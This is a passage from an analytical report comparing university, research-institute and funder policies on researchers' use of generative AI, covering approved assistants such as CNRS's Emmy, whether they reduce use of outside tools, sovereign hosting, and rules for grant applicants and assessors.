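The University of York's document combines a policy with guidance, and it can be hard to tell which parts are binding. Under the policy, researchers "must" use approved tools, while the guidance on data collection says they "should" use approved tools or seek approval for others. The university says points in the guidance are mandatory where they relate to existing university policy, so readers need to know those policies too. The University Research Committee has approved the document, but the approval and effective dates still read "TBC".

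York's rules on personal data are also difficult to reconcile. Its policy tells researchers who plan to process personal data with AI to explain this to participants and name the tools, but its guidance says they must not share "personal identifying data" with AI tools. One sensible reading is that researchers should remove identifying details first and still tell participants about the tool, since pseudonymised interviews remain personal data. But a cautious researcher could just as easily read the guidance as a ban on putting any personal data into AI tools.

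York restricts the use of AI for some research tasks, whether the tool is Gemini or ChatGPT. Researchers must not use AI to develop an ethics application, because this could suggest that they have not thought properly about the ethics of their own research. York also considers AI inappropriate for developing themes in interpretive research, such as thematic analysis of interviews.

The University of Liverpool's *University guidance on GenAI for research* is much shorter and consists mainly of examples. It describes how research support staff use GenAI themselves, such as to write first drafts of partners' letters of support, then lists "unacceptable uses". One of these is uploading unpublished research data, confidential grant proposals or participant information to "public AI tools".

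Liverpool's research page does not define public tools. Free ChatGPT presumably counts as one, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT Plus or a subscription that the laboratory bought for itself does. The page refers readers to separate pages on legal, security and data protection matters.

The wording on personal data is ambiguous too. Liverpool says it is unacceptable to enter sensitive or personal data "without consent, ethical approval or without seeking advice" from the data protection officer. This probably means that researchers need all three, but a hasty reader could conclude that a signed consent form is enough.

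The table below applies the four texts to two requests made in a personal ChatGPT account.

| Institution | Polish a published abstract | Draft an article from unpublished results |
|---|---|---|
| INRAE (Aliouat and colleagues) | Within the recommendations | Outside them; the table names ARGO |
| CEA (draft) | Allowed | Forbidden; use a suitable internal service |
| University of York | Needs IT approval for the tool | Needs an approved tool and assurances about the data |
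| University of Liverpool | Not among the unacceptable uses | Unacceptable if the account counts as a public tool |

The institutions broadly agree about the risky request but differ on the harmless one, where York is the strictest. Much of researchers' AI use is for reading and writing, so differences over harmless requests could greatly affect how many people count as breaking a rule.

### What a study of 43 universities can show

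These four texts are not a representative sample. Ng and colleagues studied a broader set of guidelines, although these mostly concern teaching. Between June and December 2024, they collected public guidelines in English from universities in the top 100 of the QS World University Rankings, and added the University of Cape Town and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. To keep American and British universities from dominating the sample, they put the universities in random order and analysed them in batches, refining their categories after each batch. Even so, 23 of the 43 universities were American or British, and none were French.

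The team coded how each university described privacy and security risks, what measures it recommended, and where it placed privacy and security among its other values, such as academic integrity. Universities widely recognised the risks to student, research and institutional data, but their instructions were less consistent. IT departments tended to respond to privacy concerns with risk assessments and monitoring, while teaching guidelines often treated privacy as an academic value and left readers to decide what to do about it.

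Coverage of attacks on AI systems was thin, and universities were also struggling to adapt their technical safeguards as more services added generative AI. Universities copied from one another and from regulators abroad, which probably helps explain why so many policies use similar principles.

The study is weaker evidence about rules for researchers. The team's search terms included "teaching" and "learning" but not "research", and few of the documents have "research" in their titles. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore has one document on teaching and another on research, and the Saudi university's guidelines are also about research. The team concentrated on university-wide documents, so it would have missed most rules set by departments and laboratories.

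Ng and colleagues also found that top-ranked universities tended to have more comprehensive and accessible policies, so guidance at the average university was probably worse than in their sample. Because the documents they studied date from 2024, they are weak evidence of what universities now tell staff about coding agents.

### Doctoral researchers

Times Higher Education reports that almost a quarter of the 217 universities surveyed by the European University Association's Council for Doctoral Education did not know how much their doctoral researchers used AI. In the same survey, 49% of universities said doctoral researchers used AI as auxiliary support, 17.5% said they used it both as support and to conduct research, and only 4% said it played no role.

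These answers come from the universities, so they are weak evidence of what doctoral researchers do. A graduate school that reports "auxiliary" use may be relying on what supervisors have noticed, and supervisors can easily miss an analysis that a candidate runs in a private account. Seventy-three percent of the universities saw AI as an opportunity for supporting research, and 47% thought it posed a challenge to academic integrity.

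Doctoral researchers often have to follow more rules than their supervisors because they are being assessed. At York, they must follow the research policy, separate guidance on AI in doctoral programmes, and a policy on transparency of authorship. Staff may use AI to translate an article into English if they are careful and the publisher allows it, but doctoral researchers may not do this if the article will form part of their thesis.

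Different rules for staff and doctoral researchers can cause trouble when they write together. Suppose a postdoc translates half of a joint article with Gemini, and the doctoral co-author later wants to include the article in a thesis. The postdoc has followed the rules for staff, but the thesis may now contain text that York's rules for doctoral researchers do not allow. The co-authors would need to discuss this before they start writing, but a general policy on approved tools would not prompt them to.

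### Where the rules fail as instructions

"Sensitive" is probably the least helpful word in these policies. In data protection law, it often refers to the special categories of personal data. On the French scale, it describes how far information of any kind may circulate, so an unpublished crop yield can be sensitive even though it isn't personal data. INRAE's guide uses the word in both senses. If a university doesn't define it, a researcher could upload a company's confidential measurements, believing they aren't sensitive because they contain no personal data.

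The Institute for Research Software avoids this problem by naming the categories of data that may need extra approval, or be forbidden, even in an approved tool: personal data, special category data, export-controlled data and data covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can check a dataset against this list much more easily than they can decide whether it is "sensitive".

Lists of tools, however, go out of date. An earlier version of the French table, INRAE's *Synthèse des solutions possibles d’IAG suivant la sensibilité des données*, dates from November 2025, when staff did not yet have ARGO. It listed an institutional service "to come". For three of the seven tasks, including writing articles, this future service was the only option for limited-distribution and confidential data, so our plant scientist would have had no recommended tool for the unpublished results.

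ARGO had filled those gaps by May 2026. But the lists for public data were the same as six months earlier, even though companies release new products quickly. They included Le Chat, whose name changed that month. INRAE warns that some of its recommendations could soon become obsolete and promises updates.

York has tried to deal with new products in its questions and answers. One question is whether researchers should use OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. York gives reasonable advice about protecting critical research skills but doesn't tell readers whether the tool is approved.

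AI features built into ordinary software are even harder for policies to cover. INRAE lists Copilot for drafting with public data and GitHub Copilot for programming, but advises against the Copilot built into Windows because of concerns about security, confidentiality and performance. Staff must therefore tell apart products that share a name, and the one they should avoid may already be on their computer.

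York acknowledges that researchers may use AI without realising it, but says they remain accountable and should check their outputs. Checking could catch an invented reference, but it would not reveal that a program had sent a confidential file to an AI provider. The IT department is much better placed to prevent that, by switching off the feature or at least telling staff which approved programs contain AI.

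Researchers in partnerships can face conflicting instructions. York lets collaborators use different assistants, as long as each has "a licensed UK/EU education/research account". If their institutions' policies differ, researchers must follow the strictest explicit prohibition, for instance on authorship. This advice is practical for most partnerships within Europe, but the account requirement, taken literally, would exclude a collaborator in Canada or Australia whose university has an equally good licence.

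Following the strictest rule works less well for someone with two employers. If one employer permits only Emmy and the other permits only Gemini, a researcher who obeys both has no permitted assistant for their joint work. The employers could solve this by agreeing which one's rules apply to each project.

Similar problems are likely in France's joint research units, where colleagues can have different employers, as in the CNRS laboratory. INRAE addresses its guide to its own staff, though two of its authors work in joint units.

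Visitors may fall outside the rules too. CEA's draft gives permission to "employees working at CEA", which does not obviously cover a visiting researcher on a foreign stipend. If such a visitor cannot log in to Maïa, they have no permitted assistant for non-public work. A visitor's own note-taking app could also send a laboratory's plans to an outside company, even if every member of staff followed the rules. In the third edition of its guidelines, from May 2026, the European Commission reminds researchers that other people may use AI to take notes in meetings or summarise confidential documents.

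### What the European Commission advises

The European Commission first published its guidelines on generative AI in research in 2024, because so many institutions were issuing their own that researchers struggled to know which to follow. The fourth edition, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research*, came out in October 2026. The Commission calls it the most extensive revision so far. It adds guidance on AI agents and more detail on peer review and the evaluation of proposals.

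The October edition is guidance, and the European Commission states that specific legal or policy requirements take precedence over it. The edition advises researchers to consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, calls confidentiality "non-negotiable", and treats disclosure as necessary for trust. It holds both researchers and their institutions accountable. This is fairer than INRAE's statement that the user alone is responsible, since an institution chooses the approved tools and writes the instructions.

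The May edition has more practical advice on choosing a tool. The European Commission told researchers to keep unpublished or sensitive work out of external systems unless they have assurances that nobody will reuse the data. It also told them to check who manages the tool, where it runs and what privacy options it has. Researchers should disclose "substantial" use, such as interpreting data or developing hypotheses. Basic editing does not count, but people could easily disagree about whether heavily rewriting a paragraph does.

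The May edition recommended that research organisations train staff at every career level, including research managers and support staff. It also recommended that they consult researchers about their AI policies and publish any exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. To improve their guidance and training, they should track which AI systems staff use and for what, according to the edition. The universities that could not describe their doctoral researchers' AI use would have to begin by collecting this information.

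The Commission also wants researchers to feel able to disclose AI use without suffering for it, which may be difficult to combine with tracking. A researcher who reports using ChatGPT at an institute that permits only its own assistant is admitting to a breach, so an institute that wants honest answers would need to promise not to punish people for giving them. The Commission also cites research suggesting that assessors may give writing a lower score when they know AI helped with it.

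The Commission's most expensive recommendation is that organisations run AI tools they govern themselves, on their own computers or in the cloud, "whenever possible and necessary". ARGO and Maïa are attempts to do this. The Commission also accepts tools governed by trustworthy third parties, such as partner research organisations, the EU or trusted countries, so a small institute could share a service with others. It is less clear whether York's licence for Gemini would qualify. York has a contract that controls what happens to its data, but Google runs the service and decides how the product develops.

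## Does providing an approved assistant reduce the use of outside tools?

An approved assistant probably reduces the use of outside tools to some extent, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on researchers. The closest evidence is DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by the French government's public-reform agency. In it, 56% of civil servants who tested a state assistant said it had led them to use tools such as ChatGPT less often at work. CNRS provided an approved assistant and told staff not to use foreign ones, but only about 4% of employees regularly used the approved one several months after its launch.

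### Emmy at CNRS

CNRS opened Emmy to its staff on 17 December 2025. According to *CNRS Launches a Secure Generative AI Tool with Mistral AI*, a notice from iSm2, a research institute in Marseille, employees could use Emmy if they wished. They were, however, required to avoid its competitors. Boucaud's notes of the laboratory meeting on 19 February 2026 contrast Emmy, the only authorised assistant, with "non-French-based technologies" such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

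The questions staff asked that day suggest what Emmy lacked. It did not include Mistral's coding agent, so programmers had lost permission to use foreign agents without getting a French one. Boucaud promised to press for programming access within IN2P3, the CNRS institute for nuclear and particle physics. Someone else asked whether a laboratory could pay for a more powerful plan, and nobody had a clear answer. Laboratories could not set up group spaces, and staff could share a document library only with colleagues who had a CNRS address.

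Nobody could say how long the licence would last. Boucaud thought CNRS would probably keep Emmy if adoption was massive. But researchers who suspect that a tool may disappear within a year have good reason not to move their work into it.

These notes come from one laboratory two months after the launch, and CNRS may have filled some of the gaps since. The largest gap is the exclusion of laboratory members employed by universities. The CNRS mathematics institute counted 3,800 researchers and faculty in its laboratories, of whom CNRS employed 450 (Insmi, 2024). If the proportions had not changed much in a year, about seven in eight of them were not entitled to use Emmy when it launched.

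In an undated article written after 12 June 2026, CNRS reported that Emmy had over 1,300 regular users, or about 4% of its roughly 34,000 employees. Even if all of them were permanent researchers, of whom CNRS has about 11,000, they would make up only about 12% of that group. CNRS did not define "regular", and more people may use Emmy occasionally.

Most CNRS staff who regularly use an AI assistant probably use one other than Emmy. In the 2024 survey of the Max Planck Society and Fraunhofer, 44% of researchers had used AI at least a few times. If the same share of CNRS staff use AI, that is about 15,000 people, and the 4% of staff who use Emmy regularly are fewer than one in ten of them. The comparison is loose because "a few times" is a much weaker test than regular use, but AI use has grown a lot since 2024.

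### Does French government policy bind researchers?

On 16 June 2026 the French government extended its own AI tools to all state employees. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) presented this as a ban on ChatGPT for civil servants, but the government's written guidance is less strict.

The *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État*, from the French government's digital directorate (DINUM), tells staff to prefer the tools their administration provides, including the state assistant that DINUM developed with Mistral. Staff should use commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini only exceptionally, and only if their administration explicitly allows the tool and the information they enter is fit to publish on the internet. The guide also advises them to avoid working through a personal account.

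Under the guide, an administration may buy paid versions of ChatGPT or Claude with contractual guarantees, and staff may then use them with precautions. A French university that bought ChatGPT Edu would therefore not breach the guide, though such licences are DINUM's second preference.

DINUM addresses the guide to all state employees, including CNRS researchers and most permanent university staff. The guide has no regulatory force, however, and it gives priority to any charter that a ministry or profession has adopted, so CNRS's own rule is the one that matters for its researchers. The guide matters more to a lecturer whose university has no AI policy, because DINUM intends it as the reference in that case. Read literally, it would require the lecturer to get explicit permission to polish a published abstract in ChatGPT. A university would probably struggle to discipline someone for breaking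 non-binding guidance alone, but the data protection and secrecy laws that the guide restates are binding.

DINUM's guide does not suit research well. Its examples are mostly administrative, such as rewriting a staff circular for managers or summarising a parliamentary report. It advises people to give AI only tasks they could do themselves. That is sensible for a circular, but less so for a mathematician who wants help with a proof they have not managed to find.

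### Has CNRS changed its position since October?

*Ce n'est pas une démonstration d'érudition, mais de force* (Lausson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once in October 2026. The release made CNRS's restriction harder to defend to mathematicians, who could now see what they might be missing. CNRS does not appear to have announced any change.

The nearest thing to an answer comes from Section 2 of the CoNRS, a committee that assesses CNRS researchers and candidates. Its *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026), published in November, cites recent results in mathematics and computer science as evidence that generative AI can be a powerful research tool. The committee will neither penalise nor encourage its use in research, but members have renounced AI, including Emmy, for their own evaluation work. It asks researchers to describe how they used AI in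 each contribution they submit.

The committee also repeats a ban on tools other than the employer's, but only for confidential or sensitive data. The rule CNRS presented to staff in February was broader, covering foreign assistants whatever the data, and an assessment committee cannot change the employer's IT rules. If a CNRS mathematician used ChatGPT to simplify a proof that contained nothing confidential, Section 2 would want them to disclose it, but doing so would mean admitting a breach of the rule as presented in February. CNRS could resolve this by stating whether its restriction applies to all work or only to non-public data.

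### Why a count of users does not answer the question

Emmy's 1,300 regular users show that some people adopted it. They do not show how many of them stopped using something else.

The number of people who use an approved assistant doesn't show how many have stopped using outside tools. At a hypothetical institute with 100 researchers, 50 use ChatGPT through personal accounts, and 40 people sign up when the institute introduces an approved assistant. If all 40 had been using ChatGPT and switch completely, outside use falls from 50 people to 10. It stays at 50 if all 40 had never used AI before, or if they are ChatGPT users who add the new tool and keep the old one. The institute's dashboard would show 40 users in all three cases.

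The global survey of employees described earlier found that some people use both approved and outside tools. An approved assistant could increase outside use if people learn the basics on it and then want something stronger. About 60% of the testers in the French ministries said their skills had improved during the trial.

A headcount also doesn't show what people do with each tool. A sociologist who moves all their interview transcripts to the approved assistant but keeps using ChatGPT to debug public code still counts as an outside user, even though the employer's main risk is gone. The number of people who enter non-public data into outside tools is therefore a better measure of success than the number who have a personal account.

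### What French civil servants reported

The state assistant trial ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with 10,000 licences. DITP and social scientists evaluated it in the economic and finance ministries and the justice ministry, using questionnaires, 19 interviews and three focus groups.

Although 56% of testers said they used foreign tools less often, 57% thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% used outside tools less but still thought they were better. One tester considered ChatGPT better than the assistant, whose answers were sometimes short and lacking in detail. An approved tool can therefore replace some use of outside tools without being as good as they are. It may only need to be good enough for a routine letter and easier to justify to a manager.

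There are several reasons to treat the 56% figure with caution. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that they used foreign tools less "thanks to" the assistant, a wording that encourages agreement. "Less often" could mean that someone stopped using ChatGPT or used it only slightly less. People who lost interest may also have stopped responding, since replies from the finance ministries fell from 1,359 at the start to 465 at the end. DITP surveyed 221 officials there who had not tried the assistant, but its published summary does not compare their use of ChatGPT with the testers'.

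The testers resembled researchers in some ways. Eighty-six percent belonged to the highest of the three civil service grades, and only a fifth were beginners with generative AI. But about 71% of their uses involved producing text, such as a draft, a summary, a translation or a piece of code. In the focus groups, the assistant cut the time needed to summarise a six-page document from 33 minutes to 28, and raised the marks two independent graders gave the summaries from about 14.2 to 15.4 out of 20. Only about 30 volunteers took part, so DITP warns against generalising.

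A similar assistant might well replace some of researchers' use of outside tools for reading and writing, but probably less of their use for programming and mathematics. A single figure for all outside use would hide this difference.

### What a useful comparison would look like

To find out whether an approved assistant reduces outside use, an employer needs to know what staff would have done without it. Comparing the same staff's outside use before and after the launch is a start, but AI use is growing quickly. Anthropic found that regular use of coding agents doubled between March and October 2026 among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed. Outside use might rise after a launch because everyone was using more AI.

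A better study would offer the assistant to some laboratories first, chosen at random, and measure outside use in all of them before and after:

Effect = (change in outside use with the assistant) − (change in outside use without it)

Suppose half of the researchers use outside tools at the start, both in laboratories that will receive the assistant and in those that won't. Six months later, the share has fallen to 40% in the laboratories with the assistant and risen to 60% in the others. The assistant has reduced outside use by 20 percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of only 10. It makes sense to give the assistant to whole laboratories because colleagues share tools and habits.

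To test whether an approved assistant reduces the use of outside tools, an employer would have to apply the same rules to researchers who have the assistant and those who don't. CNRS introduced Emmy and presented it as the only authorised assistant at about the same time, so even good data on outside use could not separate the effect of the assistant from that of the restriction. A restriction also makes people less willing to admit using outside tools, so a survey could show a fall in use even if actual use had not changed.

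A survey of French laboratories could track CNRS employees, who have Emmy, and their university colleagues, who may have no approved assistant, over time. But CNRS's restriction applies only to its own employees, so the survey would measure the combined effect of the tool and the rule.

A lottery would give clearer evidence, and universities with too few licences could run one at almost no extra cost. If 200 people apply for 67 licences, drawing names is arguably fairer than first come, first served, and the 133 who miss out become the comparison group. The university would need only two short surveys of applicants' use of outside tools in the previous month. The results would apply to people who wanted the tool, but they are the people whose behaviour a new licence is most likely to change.

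### Other ways to provide an assistant

Some universities buy a commercial assistant for the whole campus. The University of York has done this with Gemini, and in February 2025 California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. Such a licence should replace personal accounts with the same provider fairly easily, because people keep the product they know. It does much less to replace the account of a researcher who prefers Claude. Coverage figures don't measure use, because everyone at the university has access from the first day whether or not they log in. Staff are a small minority of those covered at California State, so even a count of active users could consist mostly of students.

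Other institutions, such as Michigan and Argonne, have built their own interface and connected it to several companies' models. This suits a wider range of preferences, and the institution can add a new model without asking staff to learn a new product. If one company withdraws, users can switch to another's model in the same interface. The institution usually pays by usage, so a few researchers with very long documents can cost more than hundreds who only polish emails. It also has to build features that commercial products already have, such as saved conversations, which Argonne's Argo lacked.

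Institutions can also share a service that runs on academic computers. *Coopérer pour une infrastructure d'IA générative dédiée à l'ESR* (Wong Hee Kam, 2026) describes ILaaS, a French federation that runs various language models in several data centres. A dispatcher program sends each request to a centre that runs the right model. Small universities can then use models they could not afford to host alone. In Germany, the Göttingen computing centre GWDG offers universities a similar service called Chat AI, and SURF is developing EduGenAI for the Netherlands.

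The French pilot of Mistral's tools in higher education combines this approach with a commercial product. In April 2025, the research ministry asked Amue, the universities' shared software agency, to prepare the pilot. Amue's *MISTRAL ESR Ouverture des services pour l'expérimentation sur 2026* (2026) lists two services, Le Chat and a service that gives other software access to the model Mistral Medium 3.1. The second opened on 24 February 2026.

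CSIESR's *MISTRAL ESR Expérimentations en cours* (2026) reports that 81 institutions had bought a total of 540 shares by May. The average institution paid €4,000 for 67 Le Chat users and a daily allowance of a million tokens for its other software. That is about €60 a user, and roughly 5,400 users in total. Personal plans have long cost about $20 a month, so €60 would pay for about three months.

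The price is for a pilot, which is partly meant to work out the terms of a permanent offer for 2027. The price also excludes staff time, and each institution must name at least three people to manage accounts and support. The token allowance is small for research. A million tokens would fill the context window of Michigan's GPT-4.1 about eight times, so one coding agent working on a large project could use up an institution's daily allowance.

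The university also has only 67 places for thousands of staff, so most outside use there would continue even if all 67 people gave up ChatGPT completely. CSIESR mentions a planned survey of users about both services, but surveying only users cannot measure substitution, for the reasons above. None of these institutions appears to have published figures on outside use before and after it introduced its assistant, so their experience cannot yet show which approach works best.

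### The case for sovereign tools

CNRS chose a French supplier mainly to avoid depending on foreign ones. Marie-Pierre Fontanel, its director of information systems, told CNRS that American and Chinese models dominate the market and "we have no control over our data with these". Fontanel also cited the US government's order of 12 June 2026 requiring Anthropic to cut access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) reports that France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs saw the order as a warning, amid fears of an American "kill switch".

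The episode makes the risk of suddenly losing access to a foreign model hard to dismiss. A laboratory that had built its data analysis around a withdrawn model would have to retest all of it with another. That is a reason to have a French or self-hosted alternative ready, but not to ban foreign tools, since a ban would itself deprive researchers of those models for as long as it lasted.

The data argument is stronger, at least for material that is not public. DINUM warns that storing data in Europe is not enough if the company that runs the service is subject to foreign law. The American Cloud Act, for example, lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad. A campus licence for ChatGPT with European storage would not solve that problem. CNRS's restriction is much harder to justify for a published abstract, because there is nothing to protect.

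Supporters of sovereign tools also argue that they save money. According to CNRS, replacing its outsourced Microsoft email saves €20 million over six years, and Zoom was costing it €400,000 a year. CNRS gives no savings figure for Emmy. It was already paying for email and video calls, whereas many researchers use free AI accounts or pay for their own. Emmy could therefore easily add to its spending, though better protection may be worth the money.

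Stéphanie Schaer, then head of DINUM, also argued that the state should use its purchases to develop French technology. Buying Emmy helps Mistral whether or not CNRS staff may also use Claude for public data, so her argument supports buying Emmy but is only a weak reason to exclude other tools.

The main drawback of sovereign assistants is that they are less capable. ANR, which favours "trusted" tools such as Emmy, acknowledges that the public ones are "becoming increasingly powerful". Programmers lose the most if they have no coding agent, and Anthropic's trial of Claude Code suggests that lacking one could affect how many projects researchers start.

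A sovereign assistant is harder to substitute for outside tools than a sovereign email system, because it has to compete for users. Fontanel admits that CNRS's move to a new email system brought a worse user experience and unstable service for a while. Staff had to put up with it because an employer controls its own email addresses, but a researcher who is disappointed with Emmy can open ChatGPT in another tab.

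A university that hosts an open-weight model itself avoids part of the trade-off. Its data stay on its own machines, and nobody abroad can switch off a model it has already downloaded. A policy meant to keep control of data and supply could therefore accept such models from any country. The CNRS contrast between French and foreign technologies seems to exclude DeepSeek because it is Chinese. When the model runs on a French university's computers, excluding it would need a further reason, such as the possibility of hidden flaws in the model.

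### Unmet need, or a technology to resist?

University IT managers often see the use of outside tools as a sign that staff lack something they need. Eversmann argues that stricter rules will not end unapproved AI use, which will disappear "when the sanctioned path is better than the workaround". Eversmann recommends faster approvals, plain guidance on which data may go where, and a simple way to request tools.

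This is good advice, but Eversmann offers examples instead of measurements. At Washington University in St. Louis, IT staff set up storage and computing for new researchers from the first day, which Eversmann claims almost removes the temptation to rent unofficial cloud services. Another example is Maizey, a Michigan tool that lets instructors build chatbots for their courses, so it has limited relevance to research. The French trial suggests that an approved tool can reduce outside use without being better than the outside tools. Emmy's low uptake suggests that making an approved tool available is not enough, even when alternatives are restricted.

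Treating outside use as a sign of unmet need also doesn't settle whether the employer should meet that need. For example, a researcher may want ChatGPT to judge a confidential manuscript, and a university should not help with that.

Critics of generative AI dispute that universities should supply it at all. The AI Accountability Lab's October 2026 statement makes non-use the default. Members who want to use a model are asked to write down their reasons and to look for alternatives first, including a local expert. The lab strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise findings, and calls heavy reliance on AI in its own work "wholly unacceptable". It is more open to using AI for code when the researcher has already decided on the design.

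Some of these objections are scientific. The lab asks how far anyone can trust findings that depend on a closed model that the company keeps changing and may later withdraw. A university can largely solve this problem by running a fixed version of an open-weight model, which other researchers can also run, but not by approving a commercial product that updates itself. The lab's objections to exploited labour and environmental damage would remain whichever tool the university chose, and they apply to Mistral's models as well as OpenAI's.

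French critics disagree about how far to go in opposing generative AI. Maraninchi (2026), in *Peut-on utiliser les IA génératives (IAg) dans l'enseignement supérieur et la recherche?*, argues for "active resistance" in universities and research. Maraninchi is a computer scientist in Grenoble who spent some 25 years working on the safety of critical systems. Lausson reported that after OpenAI's October release, a new group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop all collaboration with the company. Researchers could use Emmy while boycotting OpenAI, but not while resisting generative AI as such.

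The researchers' union SNCS-FSU is less hostile. *Intelligence artificielle et recherche scientifique* (Belorgey, Gauron and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the union's national council, accepts that AI saves time on well-defined tasks such as programming, translation and transcription, but warns about jobs and working conditions. It objects to large technology companies hosting a university's systems because the host gains detailed knowledge of the university's research and material for training models. That is a reason to prefer sovereign tools to American ones, but it also applies to a French company unless the contract rules out such uses. Mistral's guarantees to CNRS rule out training.

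When a university pays for an assistant and advertises it, some people who had avoided AI will start to use it, and others may feel that they are expected to. Critics are right to raise this effect, which the unmet-need argument tends to leave out. A university that looks only at outside use would count it as harmless. To detect it, the university would also have to ask how many people use any AI and whether people feel free to decline.

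If a university refuses to provide an assistant, researchers who disagree with that decision are likely to keep using consumer accounts, where their data have the least protection. The university can reduce that risk and still respect those who object to the tool by offering an assistant, keeping its use voluntary, and making sure that nobody's promotion depends on using it.

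## What do funders require of applicants and assessors?

Funders generally let applicants use generative AI and hold them responsible for what they submit. They are much stricter with assessors, who may not put a proposal into a consumer assistant or let AI judge it. Funders disagree about smaller tasks. Some let assessors use AI to search for background or improve the wording of a report, while the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has treated even using it to correct a report's grammar as a breach of confidentiality.

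### Why applicants have more freedom

An assessor who pastes a proposal into ChatGPT exposes someone else's ideas, and the applicant will probably never find out. Applicants who paste in their own drafts mostly expose their own ideas, and they can decide whether the help is worth the risk because they bear most of any loss.

A proposal can contain other people's information, such as a partner's plans or a colleague's CV. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, the policy of Britain's main public research funder, therefore forbids applicants to enter other people's personal data into generative AI tools without those people's formal consent.

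Funders choose assessors for their judgement. If an assistant writes the assessment, the funder gets an opinion it could have generated itself. If an applicant lets AI write a poor proposal, the assessors will probably notice and the proposal will fail, but few people check an assessor's report as closely.

Applicants' use of AI can still harm others by making proposals quicker to write. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and can pay for 200. If faster writing doubles the number of applications to 2,000, the success rate falls from 20% to 10% and assessors have twice as much to read, which gives them more reason to use AI to do the reading.

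### The French charter

ANR's charter of June 2026 covers applicants, panel members and outside experts. Applicants may use "public" or "trusted" assistants, but must declare AI use under three headings: drafting (including translation and rephrasing), the state of the art, and developing ideas.

ANR (2026) does not show this declaration to assessors, but uses it to analyse and monitor how applicants use AI. This protects applicants better than asking assessors to be fair, because assessors can't mark down a proposal for AI use they don't know about. It also gives applicants less reason to hide their use of AI.

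However, the headings are so broad that applicants would declare help with drafting whether Claude corrected one paragraph of English or drafted the whole proposal. The headings also do not cover which assistant the applicant used. A CNRS researcher can therefore declare AI use to ANR without revealing that they used ChatGPT against their employer's rule, and the declarations will not show ANR how common outside tools are.

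The charter's rules for assessors are based on confidentiality and "non-delegation", meaning that assessors must do the evaluation themselves. They may not upload confidential material to public tools, use AI to evaluate proposals, or have any assistant summarise a proposal they have not read in full. The last rule seems to allow an assessor who has read the whole proposal to make a summary in a trusted tool as a reminder.

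ANR lets assessors use a "trusted" and "sovereign" tool, such as the French state assistant developed by DINUM, for translation, help with drafting, and searches for references, theories or methods. Searches are the hardest of these to keep separate from evaluation. An assessor who asks how people measure carbon in soil is requesting information, but the answer to "Has anyone already done what this project proposes?" is most of a judgement about originality.

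The charter states no penalty for breaking any of these rules.

### Seven funders compared

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, uses the same two principles as ANR but explains them in nine questions and answers. The Australian Research Council's policy, ARC (2026), took effect on 28 April and applies to funding rounds opened on or after that date. In the United States, NIH has separate notices for assessors and applicants, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) covered both in a December 2023 notice. The DFG, Germany's largest research funder, published its position in September 2023.

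| Funder and date | Applicants | Assessors | Disclosure by applicants | Stated sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANR, June 2026 | May use AI; responsible for content | No confidential material in public tools; no AI evaluation; trusted tool for translation, drafting help and searches | Required under three headings | None |
| ERC, March 2026 for assessors | May use AI; responsible for content | No proposals in online tools; no AI judgement; language help and topic searches allowed | Covered by the applicant's general duty to acknowledge help | None, but a warning about liability |
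| UKRI, first issued September 2024 | May use AI, but not to write whole sections without human involvement | Language refinement only; no part of an application in generative AI | Expected for substantive use | Rejection, exclusion, loss of funding |
| NIH, June 2023 for assessors, July 2025 for applicants | No applications substantially developed by AI; six a year | No generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques | The 2025 notice limits use instead | Misconduct referral and loss of funding for applicants |
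| NSF, December 2023 | May use AI; responsible for accuracy | No proposal content in unapproved tools | Encouraged | Treated as a breach of the confidentiality pledge |
| DFG, September 2023 | AI use counts neither for nor against a proposal | No generative AI for writing reviews | Asked of researchers when they publish | General misconduct procedure |
| ARC, April 2026 | May use AI; responsible for content | Grammar, spelling, formatting and readability only; no application material in public tools | When ARC asks | Removal of the assessment; further action after an investigation |

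The DFG and NSF statements are from 2023, when chatbots could do much less and few universities had licensed one. An assessor for either funder should check for newer instructions before relying on the 2023 statements.

Funders differ on which uses of AI applicants must disclose. UKRI distinguishes substantive use, such as generating hypotheses, analysing data or writing an abstract, from minimal use, such as translating an application into English or shortening it. Applicants need not disclose minimal use. ANR treats translation as substantive and requires applicants to declare it.

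UKRI's rule on substantive use of AI is loosely worded. Applicants are "expected to be transparent", but the examples are of use that "could be declared". Wellcome, a large British medical charity, has a clearer rule. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires a declaration, with some exceptions. Both funders signed the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which seven British organisations revised in June 2026. The statement recommends acknowledging any AI output in an application as best practice, but refers applicants to each funder for the actual requirement.

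The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, does not ask applicants to declare AI use. Its *The use of generative AI* (2025) reports that AI could not independently write a convincing proposal in the foundation's own tests, though this may not hold for newer models. The foundation's selection process is a better argument for not requiring a declaration, because the research outline is only one part of the application and the foundation asks the applicant's host in Germany how the two came into contact and how the proposal arose.

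The December 2023 guidelines from China's science ministry forbid researchers to have generative AI write application materials directly. UKRI's rule is easier to satisfy. It bans generating a section "without human involvement", and an applicant who types a detailed prompt and edits the result has clearly been involved.

UKRI has the most detailed list of penalties. If an investigation upholds an allegation of misconduct involving AI, even in part, UKRI may reject the application, bar the person from applying or reviewing for any period, remove them from a project, end the funding for their research or reclaim unspent money. Some of these penalties would affect the university and colleagues who did nothing wrong. An assessor who pasted one paragraph into ChatGPT would be unlikely to face the most severe penalties.

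### NIH's ban and its limit on applications

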